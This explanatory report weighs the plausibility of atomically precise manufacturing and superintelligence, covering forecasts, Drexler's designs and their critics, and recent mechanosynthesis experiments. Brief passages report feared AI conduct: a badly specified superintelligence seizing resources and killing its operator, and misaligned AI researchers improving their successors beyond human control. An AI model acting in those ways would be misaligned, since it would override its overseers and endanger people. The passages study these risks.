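# Are advanced nanotechnology and superintelligence plausible enough to plan for, and how likely are they?

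## What do the two terms mean, and why are they on lists of existential risks?

Advanced nanotechnology is a proposed kind of manufacturing in which machinery with parts measured in billionths of a metre would make a wide range of high-performance products quickly and cheaply. Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive work. Neither existed in early December 2026, but both have been discussed for decades in the study of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. Some writers think either technology could cause such a disaster, and that preparation would have to begin before the technology arrives.

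### Two meanings of "nanotechnology"

Most of what companies sell and governments fund as nanotechnology has little to do with the advanced nanotechnology on lists of existential risks. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and an atom is 0.1 to 0.2 nanometres across). That definition covers carbon nanotubes and scanning tunnelling microscopes, which can move single atoms around on a surface. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a brief investigation by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), excludes both because neither allows programmable manufacturing of objects at everyday scale. The 2015 US budget gave the Initiative more than $1.5 billion, but Open Philanthropy found no focused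 research effort towards atomically precise manufacturing.

Advanced nanotechnology here means atomically precise manufacturing (APM), an idea of the engineer Eric Drexler. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in solution and react when they happen to meet in the right way. Drexler envisions a desktop "nanofactory" in which arrays of tiny devices grip reactive molecules and carry them to chosen places in a chosen order, so that each atom of the product ends up where the design specifies. Making chemical bonds by mechanically positioning molecules is called mechanosynthesis.

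People use "APM" loosely, which makes it hard to say how likely it is. Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, therefore split it into three grades:

- *Core APM* is any system of atomically precise nanoscale machines that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful, atomically precise products. Nature already has it. A ribosome, the part of a cell that joins amino acids into proteins, qualifies.
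- *Complex APM* is an intricate system of very stiff machines that work in a vacuum and perform many operations per second. They pass their output to progressively larger assembly systems, so that the final product can be as big as a laptop or bigger. Machines and products need only be mostly atomically precise.
- *Consequential APM* is complex APM that makes a wide range of complex, very high-performance products for $1,000 per kilogram or less, with each kilogram of machinery turning out a kilogram of product in three days or less.

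Drexler's figures are much more ambitious, at about a dollar per kilogram and three hours. Snodin allows a thousand times the cost and 24 times the time because he thinks even that would be an extremely powerful technology. Ribosomes prove that core APM is possible, but as Snodin points out, nobody has a comparable existence proof for the other two grades.

Advanced nanotechnology is a still broader term, covering any nanoscale machinery that roughly matches the output of consequential APM, including designs that depend less on stiff parts or mechanical positioning. Snodin guesses that if advanced nanotechnology existed in 2040, there is about an 80% chance it would look unlike complex APM. If he is roughly right, showing that Drexler's design cannot work would rule out only some of the ways advanced nanotechnology could be built.

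### Superintelligence and the milestones short of it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's late-1990s paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* gave an early definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. A machine that beats every mathematician at proving theorems but is mediocre at everything else does not qualify. Bostrom did not specify how much smarter the intellect must be. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines a superintelligence as one that is ahead of the best humans in nearly all cognitive work by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

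Forecasters also use milestones that fall short of this. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the same group's forecast of November 2026, focuses on the superhuman AI researcher. Roughly, this is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The next milestone is top-expert-dominating AI, which matches or exceeds top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group expects the first to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and puts the chance of the second arriving before 2028 at 35–65%.

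Transformative AI, unlike superintelligence, is defined by its effects. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) uses the term for AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could do this while still being worse than people at many things, if it were cheap and widespread enough. The definition also excludes a superintelligence that its owners keep switched off, since it would have no such effect.

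A probability for "advanced AI" means very little unless the forecaster specifies which meaning they have in mind, and sometimes even careful wording doesn't make that clear. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to outperform humans at every task, and when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first milestone by 2047 and of the second by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so reaching the first milestone should mean reaching, or nearly reaching, the second.

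The dates are now of historical interest, but the gap of about 70 years is still instructive. Gaps of more than 60 years also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and the survey team could not explain the gaps. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may have predicted when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. Both years, which could be quoted as "when researchers expect human-level AI", therefore reflect the wording of the question as much as what researchers believed.

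On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so a US government document from this period may use the new term for an ordinary chatbot. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay unchanged for now. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. This report uses "superintelligence" in the older, narrower sense.

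### How the two technologies got onto the agenda

Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) developed a theme from a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. It envisioned tiny "assemblers" that would bond atoms into almost any stable pattern, making medical robots that clear blocked capillaries and devices that scrub pollutants from the air. The book also discussed artificial intelligence and raised the possibility of self-replicating machines running out of control, a scenario now called grey goo. In 1992 Drexler published *Nanosystems*, a technical treatment of the physics. He told Open Philanthropy that he regards the assemblers in the 1986 book as more uncertain than the nanofactories he has described since.

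Sixteen years after Drexler's first book, Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, set both technologies in a general scheme. By an existential risk he meant the threat of an outcome that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and he sorted such outcomes into four classes:

- In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate.
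- In a *crunch*, human life goes on, but humanity never develops into the technologically enhanced "posthuman" civilisation that Bostrom thinks it could become.
- In a *shriek*, a posthuman civilisation arises but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to end intelligent life on Earth. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, ahead of nuclear war. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, accidental misuse of nanotechnology sixth, and asteroids tenth of eleven. Superintelligence also appears among the shrieks, in a scenario where it takes over and pursues faulty goals without killing everyone. Bostrom offered the ranking as a basis for discussion and did not derive it from data,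 so it is good evidence only of what a leading thinker on the subject feared in 2002. Such lists still had an effect, since one of the two reasons Open Philanthropy gave for looking into APM in 2015 was that comprehensive surveys of global catastrophic risks discussed it.

### What people fear from each

Most of the danger in advanced nanotechnology comes from its usefulness, because a factory that can make nearly anything can make weapons and more factories. The first concern on Open Philanthropy's list is that a very small manufacturing base could produce new weapons quickly and cheaply from abundant raw materials. It considers drones and uranium-enriching centrifuges especially worrying. A terrorist group might then be able to arm itself on a scale that now requires a state. Bostrom observed that such production would be hard to police because it needs no rare isotopes or large, easily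 identified plant.

States could be dangerous to one another too. Bostrom reports an argument that two roughly equal rivals with this technology would be less stable than nuclear rivals in two ways. Each would have a dominant incentive to keep building up its arsenal and, in a crisis, to strike first. But Snodin thinks that states might replace nuclear and biological weapons with new ones that are more useful to them and less likely to end civilisation. He is very unsure whether the technology would be good or bad on balance.

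Grey goo is the most famous of the dangers and probably the least pressing. In this scenario, tiny self-replicating machines outcompete living things and consume the Earth's resources to make copies of themselves. Bostrom took the deliberate version seriously because he thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than a global defence against one. He worried less about accidents, because engineers could avoid self-replication altogether or make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that grey goo could happen only by deliberate design. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, think runaway replicators are physically possible but expect other risks from APM to be both likelier and earlier. The low priority that people close to the idea give grey goo is a reason to judge the risk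 mainly by weapons and arms races.

The first fear about superintelligence is loss of control. Bostrom describes a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. A machine could do this without malice if its goal were badly specified and it had the power to carry it out. In 2026 the worry has become more specific. Lifland and colleagues argue that AI companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, meaning to make it reliably pursue the aims they intend. They add that a misaligned one set to improve its own successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as finding it hard to imagine that people could keep control of fully unconstrained self-improvement by AI.

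The second fear is that a small group of people could control the first superintelligence and choose its goals. Bostrom wrote that they might then form a stable world government that reflected only their own values, an outcome he classed as a shriek. Solving the technical problem of control would not prevent this and might make it easier.

### Credence, conditional probability and expected value

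Superintelligence has no past occurrences to count, so any probability assigned to it has to be a credence, meaning a degree of belief based on what one knows. Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb test. Some people worried at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people had to decide using the knowledge they had. Betting odds often reveal a person's credence, but they fail for extinction because, as he remarks, nobody would be paid whether they won or lost.

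A conditional probability is how likely someone thinks one thing is, assuming another is true. Snodin gives complex APM a 50% chance of being feasible and, if it is, gives consequential APM a 10–50% chance. Multiplying the two gives consequential APM an overall chance of 5–25%.

Expected value takes the stakes into account by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. As an example, we can combine 30%, the middle of Snodin's conditional range, with some invented figures. If consequential APM is feasible, we assume a one-in-ten chance that somebody builds it within fifty years, in which case a $10 million research programme today would prevent $2 billion of damage. The chance that the programme proves useful is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 1.5%. Its expected benefit is 1.5% of $2 billion, which is $30 million, or three times its cost, even though there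 is a 98.5% chance that it prevents no damage. With 10% in place of 30%, the expected benefit falls to $10 million and the programme only breaks even. The case for spending in this example therefore depends on a probability that Snodin himself calls very unstable.

People also tend to leave out a forecast's conditions when they repeat it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel about artificial general intelligence. It defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast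 for the year was 2050. Together, the two answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2050, and even odds some years later. Someone who left out the condition would wrongly report even odds by 2050.

Whether to plan for either technology depends on whether it can be built, when it might arrive, and what that means for action now. The answers can seem inconsistent. Snodin gave advanced nanotechnology a 20–70% chance of being possible in principle and, if it is possible, a median arrival date of 2110. He still suggested, very tentatively, that two or three people should be spending at least half their working time on it within three years.

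## Do physics and chemistry allow advanced nanotechnology?

The case that advanced nanotechnology is possible rests mainly on one book, Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992). Much of the public argument has instead been about the tiny "assemblers" in his popular 1986 book. Some well-known objections therefore don't apply to the later design, though others that get less attention apply directly.

### The design in *Nanosystems*

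Drexler first calculates how much very small parts shake, how often they would put a molecule in the wrong place, and how much heat they would give off. He then designs components such as bearings, gears and pumps, and combines them into a factory. Only the last two chapters discuss how anyone might build the first such factory.

The machines would be diamondoid, meaning made of dense, strongly bonded carbon similar to diamond. Drexler wants stiff materials because stiff parts bend less when heat shakes them. The machines would work in a vacuum, because in a liquid the reactive molecules they carry would soon combine with whatever they bumped into. In a vacuum, the molecules could touch only what the machinery brought to them, so their position would determine which bonds formed. Belts and rollers would handle the repetitive steps, and movable arms would handle the steps that vary.

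A single arm makes very little, so the design needs a huge number working in parallel. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes Drexler's arm as 30 nanometres wide and 100 long, with roughly ten million atoms including its supports. If it added a million carbon atoms a second to a product, it would take ten seconds to handle as many atoms as it contains. A kilogram of carbon has about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so making a kilogram in 10,000 seconds would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ arms, weighing about a gram in total. The equipment that sorts raw materials, joins parts and removes heat would add much more weight, but the calculation shows why Drexler thinks a factory could fit on a desk.

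The last step is to have factories build other factories. As Freitas and Merkle explain, specialised devices in the design would together make all the parts of another factory, though no single device can copy itself.

Open Philanthropy reproduces the performance figures from the first page of the book. The main ones are:

- positioning of reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres;
- more than a million mechanosynthetic operations per second by each device;
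- assembly of a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or about two and three-quarter hours;
- computers that perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second for each watt of power;
- large components with a tensile strength above 50 billion pascals, far beyond any steel;
- production systems that double their own capital stock in under 10,000 seconds.

At that rate of doubling, a one-kilogram factory could become a tonne of factories in a little over a day.

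These figures come from calculations about separate parts of the system, and some parts have had much more attention than others. Chris Phoenix, a proponent of advanced nanotechnology, wrote in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that many authors had considered one or more of the steps from molecules to products, but none had described a complete factory.

### How much a nanoscale arm shakes

At room temperature everything vibrates, and an arm that places single molecules has to vibrate by less than the distance between one atom and the next. The size of the vibration is easy to estimate if we treat the arm as a spring. Its stiffness *s* is the force needed to push the tip a given distance, in newtons per metre. Moving the tip a distance *x* from its intended position stores an energy of ½*sx*². A standard result in the physics of heat gives such a spring an average energy of ½*kT*, where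 *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Setting the two equal gives an average *x*² of *kT*/*s*, so the typical error is

σ = √(*kT*/*s*).

At 300 kelvin, or about 27 °C, *kT* is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The relevant comparison for σ is the length of a bond between two carbon atoms, about 0.15 nanometres.

| Arm | Stiffness | Typical error σ | Chance of being more than 0.15 nm off along one axis |
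|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff, diamondoid | 10 N/m | 0.02 nm | below one in a trillion |
| Soft, protein-like | 0.1 N/m | 0.2 nm | nearly one in two |

A hundredfold difference in stiffness changes σ only tenfold, but the errors follow a bell curve, whose tails shrink extremely fast. This is why Drexler insists on stiff materials. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas 1999) gives the calculated error rate of Drexler's arm as 10⁻¹⁵ per reaction when it has to pick the correct end of a carbon–carbon double bond. At this rate, an arm building a copy of itself would have about a one in 100 million chance of making any mistake. A kilogram of product would still contain some 50 billion misplaced atoms, so products would have to tolerate some defects.

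Critics also told Drexler that quantum uncertainty would blur the positions of the atoms. In *Virtual Molecular Reality*, Minsky recalls colleagues raising this objection and replies that Drexler had calculated many of these uncertainties and shown that the sceptics were usually wrong. At ordinary temperatures, heat is a bigger problem than quantum uncertainty.

A soft arm can still be accurate if it handles bigger pieces, because the nearest wrong site is then further away. In *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, a talk at a US Department of Energy workshop, Drexler (2015) proposed sites about one nanometre apart. He set this spacing at eight σ, which puts the chance of an error below 10⁻¹⁴. σ is therefore 0.125 nanometres, and the formula gives a required stiffness of about 0.25 newtons per metre. That is two and a half times the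 stiffness of the protein-like arm in the table and a fortieth of the diamondoid arm's.

The machine in this later proposal is a box 50 to 100 nanometres across that works in a liquid. Its parts are made of folded protein or DNA. It moves a catalytic tool to chosen sites on the workpiece and activates them. Ready-made building blocks then drift in and bind to the active sites, so the machinery doesn't have to carry or grip them. The cycle then repeats with another type of block.

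Drexler tentatively suggested that such machines might produce their own weight in products each day, well within the three days allowed by Snodin's definition of consequential APM. But the products would be made of coarse blocks and would not be as strong as diamond, and Drexler presents the machines as an early step toward better ones. They are more plausible than the 1992 factory, but would be less capable.

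### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene, was Drexler's most famous critic. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would need many manipulator arms to control all the atoms around the place where a bond forms, and that this raised two fundamental problems. The arms' "fingers" are themselves made of atoms, so there isn't enough room for all of them (the "fat fingers" problem). The atom being moved would also stick to the finger holding it, so the assembler often couldn't release it in the right place (the "sticky fingers" problem).

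Drexler and several colleagues replied that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can be fixed to a surface while a single tip brings the other, without controlling every nearby atom. They accepted that stickiness would rule out some reactions but saw no reason to think it would rule out all. They also pointed to the ribosome, which suffers from neither problem. Smalley had assumed a billion operations per second, a thousand times the rate in *Nanosystems*. Drexler's group objected that nobody had proposed such a speed, and that diamondoid machines running that fast would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds.

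The two men debated again in December 2003 in a *Chemical & Engineering News* feature, which Baum (2003) introduced under the title *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley now agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he said that enzymes work in water, and that water-based biology cannot make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He asked Drexler what kind of enzyme-like chemistry would work without water. Drexler answered that his design needed neither enzymes nor a solvent, because the machinery would prevent unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were in position. Smalley was not convinced, because he thought that pushing two molecules together along a few directions would usually give the wrong product.

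The fingers objection applies to a popular picture of assemblers that pick up atoms one by one and can "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", as the 1986 book put it, though Drexler added in the same book that there were structures they could not build. The objection does not apply to the 1992 design, which has no crowd of fingers around each atom. Smalley's later point about chemistry does apply to that design, because nobody knows how many useful reactions will work when a machine forces molecules together in a vacuum. Some will, and by 2006 a few experiments with microscope tips had shown some control over strong bonds. But a factory would need a whole set of reliable reactions, including the ones that recharge its tools.

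Sceptics of Drexler did not think Smalley had won. Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, asked on his blog Soft Machines, *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* (molecular nanotechnology), and answered no. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who works with the microscopes in question, was harsher on Smalley. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he said that Smalley had raised other important criticisms but had misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis.

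### Objections that reach the 1992 design

Jones had read *Nanosystems* closely, and after a public debate at Nottingham in August 2005 he wrote *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, which lists what he saw as the book's weak points. He thinks Drexler underestimated how hard everything is at the nanoscale, but he does not believe that Drexler's machines would break any law of physics. The first five challenges concern the detailed design.

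Jones accepts that Drexler's method of calculating thermal motion is correct. But *Nanosystems* applies it to only one engineering design, the tip of a positioning arm, and an accurate tip is not enough. The arm's mounting also shakes, as does whatever holds the workpiece. If a 10 N/m arm stands on a mounting with a stiffness of 1 N/m, the two behave like springs joined end to end, with a combined stiffness of about 0.9 N/m. Under the formula above, the typical error rises from 0.02 to 0.07 nanometres, and the chance of missing by more than a bond length rises from less than one in a trillion to about one in forty. A designer could avoid this by making the mounting very stiff, but would then have to do the same for every part between the tool and the workpiece. Jones asked for simulations of whole machines in which nothing is artificially held still.

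He was also unsure whether the parts would keep their shape. Diamondoid gears and bearings have strained bonds and a lot of surface for their size, and atoms at a clean surface often rearrange themselves into a more stable pattern. Some small diamond clusters, for instance, are most stable with a coating similar to graphite. A part can survive in a less stable form if the energy barrier to rearrangement is higher than the energy available to cross it.

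Friction could supply that energy. Drexler's perfectly smooth surfaces should slide easily, and Jones agrees that friction between clean diamond surfaces would be low by everyday standards. But where he could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low. The machines would have enormous internal surfaces and run at very high power, so even a little friction might heat them enough to make unstable parts change shape. Slower machines would produce less heat, so this objection counts more against the million operations per second than against the basic idea.

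Two other components exist only as rough designs. Drexler's electric motor passes charge across tiny gaps, and the current depends so strongly on the width of each gap that thermal shaking could disrupt it. The factory also needs a way to let raw materials into its vacuum while keeping out water and oxygen, which would damage the machinery. Drexler points out that cells have pumps that let in selected molecules. Jones replies that these pumps work because they are flexible, and that a calcium pump can tolerate letting the wrong ion through occasionally. A rigid pump for the factory would have to be far more selective. When a reader suggested filters that give perfect purity, Jones answered that thermodynamics forbids perfect separation, so designers would need to know how much contamination the machines could survive.

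The sixth challenge is finding a path to advanced nanotechnology. Some proponents want to build diamondoid parts directly with microscope tips, which Jones considers formidably difficult. Drexler prefers to start with soft machines in water and use them to make harder ones. Jones likes the first half of that plan but cannot see how a designer would get from flexible machines in water to rigid machines in a vacuum, since the two need incompatible environments and design styles. In his 2015 talk, Drexler sketched a series of improvements, with smaller blocks, denser bonding and stiffer materials at each stage. This answers Jones in outline, but nobody has specified the machine at the point where the series moves from water to vacuum.

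Moriarty mainly objects to the range of materials that proponents claim their methods would cover. In an interview quoted by IEEE Spectrum, he said he had never understood why they thought their schemes would extend to practically all the elements in the periodic table. Each surface has its own chemistry, so success with one is little evidence of success with another. This is a strong argument against a machine that makes almost anything, but a weaker one against *Nanosystems*, where Drexler concentrates on diamondoid structures. Open Philanthropy could not tell how much the two men disagreed. Even if Moriarty is right, the reasons for concern remain, because a factory limited to carbon and a few other elements could still make weapons and computers.

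In the comments under his list, Jones also wrote that if he had to review a $50 million proposal to develop the technology, he would reject it but offer $2 million for preliminary studies and invite the applicants back in two years. He added that very few scientists thought the idea had the remotest chance of working. His offer suggests that he saw open questions that research could answer, even though he expected most of the answers to be unfavourable.

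### What the ribosome proves

Everyone in this dispute accepts that living cells contain molecular machines. A bacterial ribosome consists of about 55 proteins and several strands of RNA, which can assemble themselves in a test tube under the right conditions. The assembled ribosome then builds other molecules according to instructions. Molecular machines are therefore possible in general, and at least some can control where a bond forms.

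The ribosome's existence doesn't show that stiff machines can do the same in a vacuum. A ribosome is flexible and depends on the surrounding water. It relies on random thermal motion to bring the next amino acid, whereas Drexler's factory would have to suppress that motion. It also makes only one kind of product, a chain of amino acids that folds by itself after assembly. At the Nottingham debate, Jones accepted the existence proof and then asked whether it proved Drexler's version feasible (transcript published with Moriarty, 2005). In a discussion at The New Atlantis, he called the step from ribosomes to tiny factories an "important missing link".

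The ribosome is better evidence for Drexler's later, water-based machine, which also uses soft parts and gets its materials by diffusion. Jones is optimistic about this general approach. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* he says biology proves "radical nanotechnology" to be possible in principle, and he imagines synthetic materials that work on some of the same principles as cells. Soft, water-based machines might count as advanced nanotechnology even if a diamondoid factory never works, but they would have to make a wide range of high-performance products quickly and cheaply, which no cell does.

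### Two official reviews

In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, Britain's national academies of science and engineering, reviewed nanotechnology and reported that they had found nothing in peer-reviewed journals to suggest that Drexler's molecular machines were possible. But Open Philanthropy found that only two pages of the review discuss related ideas. The sources on those pages are the Drexler–Smalley correspondence, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. The pages also seem to be about the assemblers Drexler described in 1986, so the review is weak evidence against his 1992 design.

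A US National Research Council committee examined the question more carefully after Congress asked for a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into larger structures. The committee held a workshop in February 2005 and chose to consider molecular manufacturing as well. It published its findings in the Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of a larger review of US nanotechnology.

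The committee concluded that self-assembly can make materials and moderately complex devices but becomes unreliable as the number of parts grows, because it cannot correct errors and each part adds to the chance of a serious one. With a one in a million chance of error per part, an object of a million parts has about a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Making anything very complex therefore requires either constraining how the parts move, as Drexler's machines would, or removing bad parts.

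The committee reached no verdict on those machines. It found no specific error in Drexler's calculations and acknowledged that his arguments used accepted science. But it found his ideas hard to evaluate, mainly because many of the key concepts had not been demonstrated in experiments. Scientists usually test claims against nature, and engineers usually design things they can build more or less immediately. Drexler had instead calculated how machines would perform if they were built with tools that did not yet exist. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable once made without showing how to make it.

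The committee therefore judged that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency that such systems would eventually reach. Those quantities determine whether the systems could transform manufacturing or would only be of interest in the laboratory. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, took this as encouragement and headlined its summary *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

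For comparison, the committee mentioned Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian schoolteacher who worked out the theory of space travel by rocket in 1903, and present-day studies of space elevators. A rocket put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, but nobody has built a space elevator. Both ideas began as sound calculations about machines that no one could yet make, and in 1903 the calculations alone would not have shown whether anyone would ever build a rocket that could reach space.

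### How much "not refuted" is worth

Drexler's supporters often point out that nobody has found a fatal error in *Nanosystems*. How much this counts depends on how likely someone was to find such an error if it existed. Suppose a review never condemns a workable design. If it is thorough enough to expose 80% of unworkable designs, passing it multiplies the odds that a design is workable by five. If it is superficial and exposes only 20%, passing it raises those odds by only a quarter.

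*Nanosystems* has received fairly superficial scrutiny. Open Philanthropy reported in 2015 that few nanoscientists knew Drexler's work well and that nobody had formally published a comprehensive critique. Many scientists thought the idea too implausible to spend time on, which is evidence of expert opinion but not a test of the design. Some parts of the design are also too sketchy to refute. For example, a critic can't show that the motor fails until somebody specifies its materials and the position of its atoms. The proponents' own list, *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, opens by saying that a great many problems must be solved even to demonstrate feasibility.

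The lack of a refutation is stronger evidence for the basic physics than for the performance figures. Many people can check the formula for thermal motion, and Jones, who had every reason to look for a mistake, agreed with it, so the claim that some machine could position molecules accurately enough to build with them is fairly secure. It is less certain that a desktop factory could produce a kilogram in under three hours, because that requires low friction, stable surfaces, working vacuum pumps and a complete set of reactions, all at once. Jones could check the book's estimates against detailed simulations only for friction, and those estimates were too optimistic. A working motor or pump of the kind Drexler drew would be much better evidence for his factory than another decade without a refutation.

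## How far has building with single atoms and molecules come?

Nobody has built a motor or pump of the kind Drexler drew. But since late 2025 a Canadian company has published experiments on whether pushing molecules together in a vacuum can reliably give the intended product, a narrower question that Smalley raised.

Researchers are pursuing advanced nanotechnology by two routes, called "hard" and "soft" after the materials they use. The hard route uses scanning probe microscopes, which can push or pull single atoms with a fine tip that moves over a surface. The soft route starts with molecules such as proteins and DNA that fold into useful shapes by themselves, and its advocates hope to use these to build stiffer machines later. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Snodin guessed in 2022 that $10–100 million a year was going to work aimed fairly well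 at advanced nanotechnology. Most of it went to the hard route, which he did not think was the most promising.

### Folding DNA and proteins

DNA is a convenient building material because a strand sticks to any strand with the matching sequence. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, a chemist mixes one long strand with a couple of hundred short ones. Each short strand binds to separate stretches of the long one and pulls them together. A designer can choose the short sequences so that the long strand folds into a planned shape about 100 nanometres across. Billions of copies form at once in a test tube.

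Proteins are harder to design because it is difficult to predict how a chain of amino acids will fold. AI has made this much easier. The 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry went to David Baker, whose laboratory designs proteins that do not occur in nature, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Snodin had already identified Baker's work and AlphaFold as relevant to the soft route. He also mentioned Christian Schafmeister's spiroligomers, synthetic chains that are stiffer than proteins because their links are joined by two bonds instead of one.

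Advocates of the soft route take proteins out of the cell and use them as construction material, whereas researchers in synthetic biology make small changes to the machines inside living cells. Snodin found the soft route more plausible, because small changes to biological machines have unpredictable effects and the machines often stop working outside their usual conditions.

The soft route also needs a machine, made from folded parts, that can put further building blocks wherever its operator chooses, like the box Drexler proposed in 2015. Snodin wrote in 2022 that this kind of positional assembly with large protein structures might be the first step on the route, but that nobody had demonstrated it despite significant progress in protein engineering. Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, counts folded DNA and AI-designed proteins among the things researchers can now make, but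 still describes the nanofactory as a long-term goal. Better design tools have made the parts easier to obtain, but they are weaker evidence that anyone is close to building the machine.

### A microscope with its tip and sample swapped

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp metal tip about a nanometre above a surface and applies a voltage. Electrons cross the gap, and the current falls so steeply as the gap widens that the microscope can detect single atoms. The tip can also move atoms. In 1989 researchers at IBM spelled the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms, and by 2016 a group in Delft had stored a kilobyte of data in the positions of single atoms.

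Both groups slid atoms across a flat surface. Building upwards with strong chemical bonds is harder, partly because the experimenter has to know what is on the end of the tip. A metal tip usually ends in an unknown arrangement of atoms, and that arrangement can change whenever the tip touches something.

CBN Nano Technologies, in Ottawa, has found a way around this. The company dates from 2017, and its sister firm, the Canadian Bank Note Company, makes passports and currency, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019). Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, reported that the federal government put $40 million into a five-year, $220 million project to commercialise the technology behind atomically precise manufacturing. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, whose 2004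 book described Drexler's arm, co-wrote some of the company's papers.

Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) describe the company's method in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. The microscope's tip is a blunt silicon pyramid, which they heat to 1,200 °C until its top is a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across. This terrace is the workpiece. They scatter tall molecules of exactly known structure on the surface facing it, and each upright molecule acts as a tip. When the pyramid passes over a molecule, the microscope records an image of the terrace. Moving to the next molecule is like changing the tip, except that the new tip can image the same atoms straight away.

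The molecules also carry the building material. Each has a rigid cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom in it, three legs that attach to the silicon below, and a pair of carbon atoms on top, capped by an iodine atom. In their first test, Barrera and colleagues used these molecules to pull single hydrogen atoms off the terrace. They succeeded in 27 of 28 trials and applied no voltage during the reaction.

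### One placement, step by step

Removing an atom is only half of construction. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same equipment to add carbon. They worked in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, or −269 °C. Their silicon terrace had a coat of hydrogen, which stops it reacting with whatever comes near, and its atoms lay in parallel rows with shallow troughs between them. A placement goes as follows:

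1. The operators scan the site with an intact molecule.
2. They use voltage pulses to knock off two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough. This leaves two silicon atoms that are each ready to form a bond.
3. They move the molecule away from the site and raise the voltage until its iodine cap comes off, exposing a very reactive carbon atom. The image changes when this happens, so they can tell that it has worked.
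4. They line the molecule up with the middle of the prepared pair, set the voltage to zero and switch off the automatic height control. From here on, only mechanical movement drives the reaction.
5. They bring the two surfaces together and pull them apart again. They then rescan, and repeat the movement 0.05 nanometres deeper each time until the image shows a change.
6. They move to a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result.

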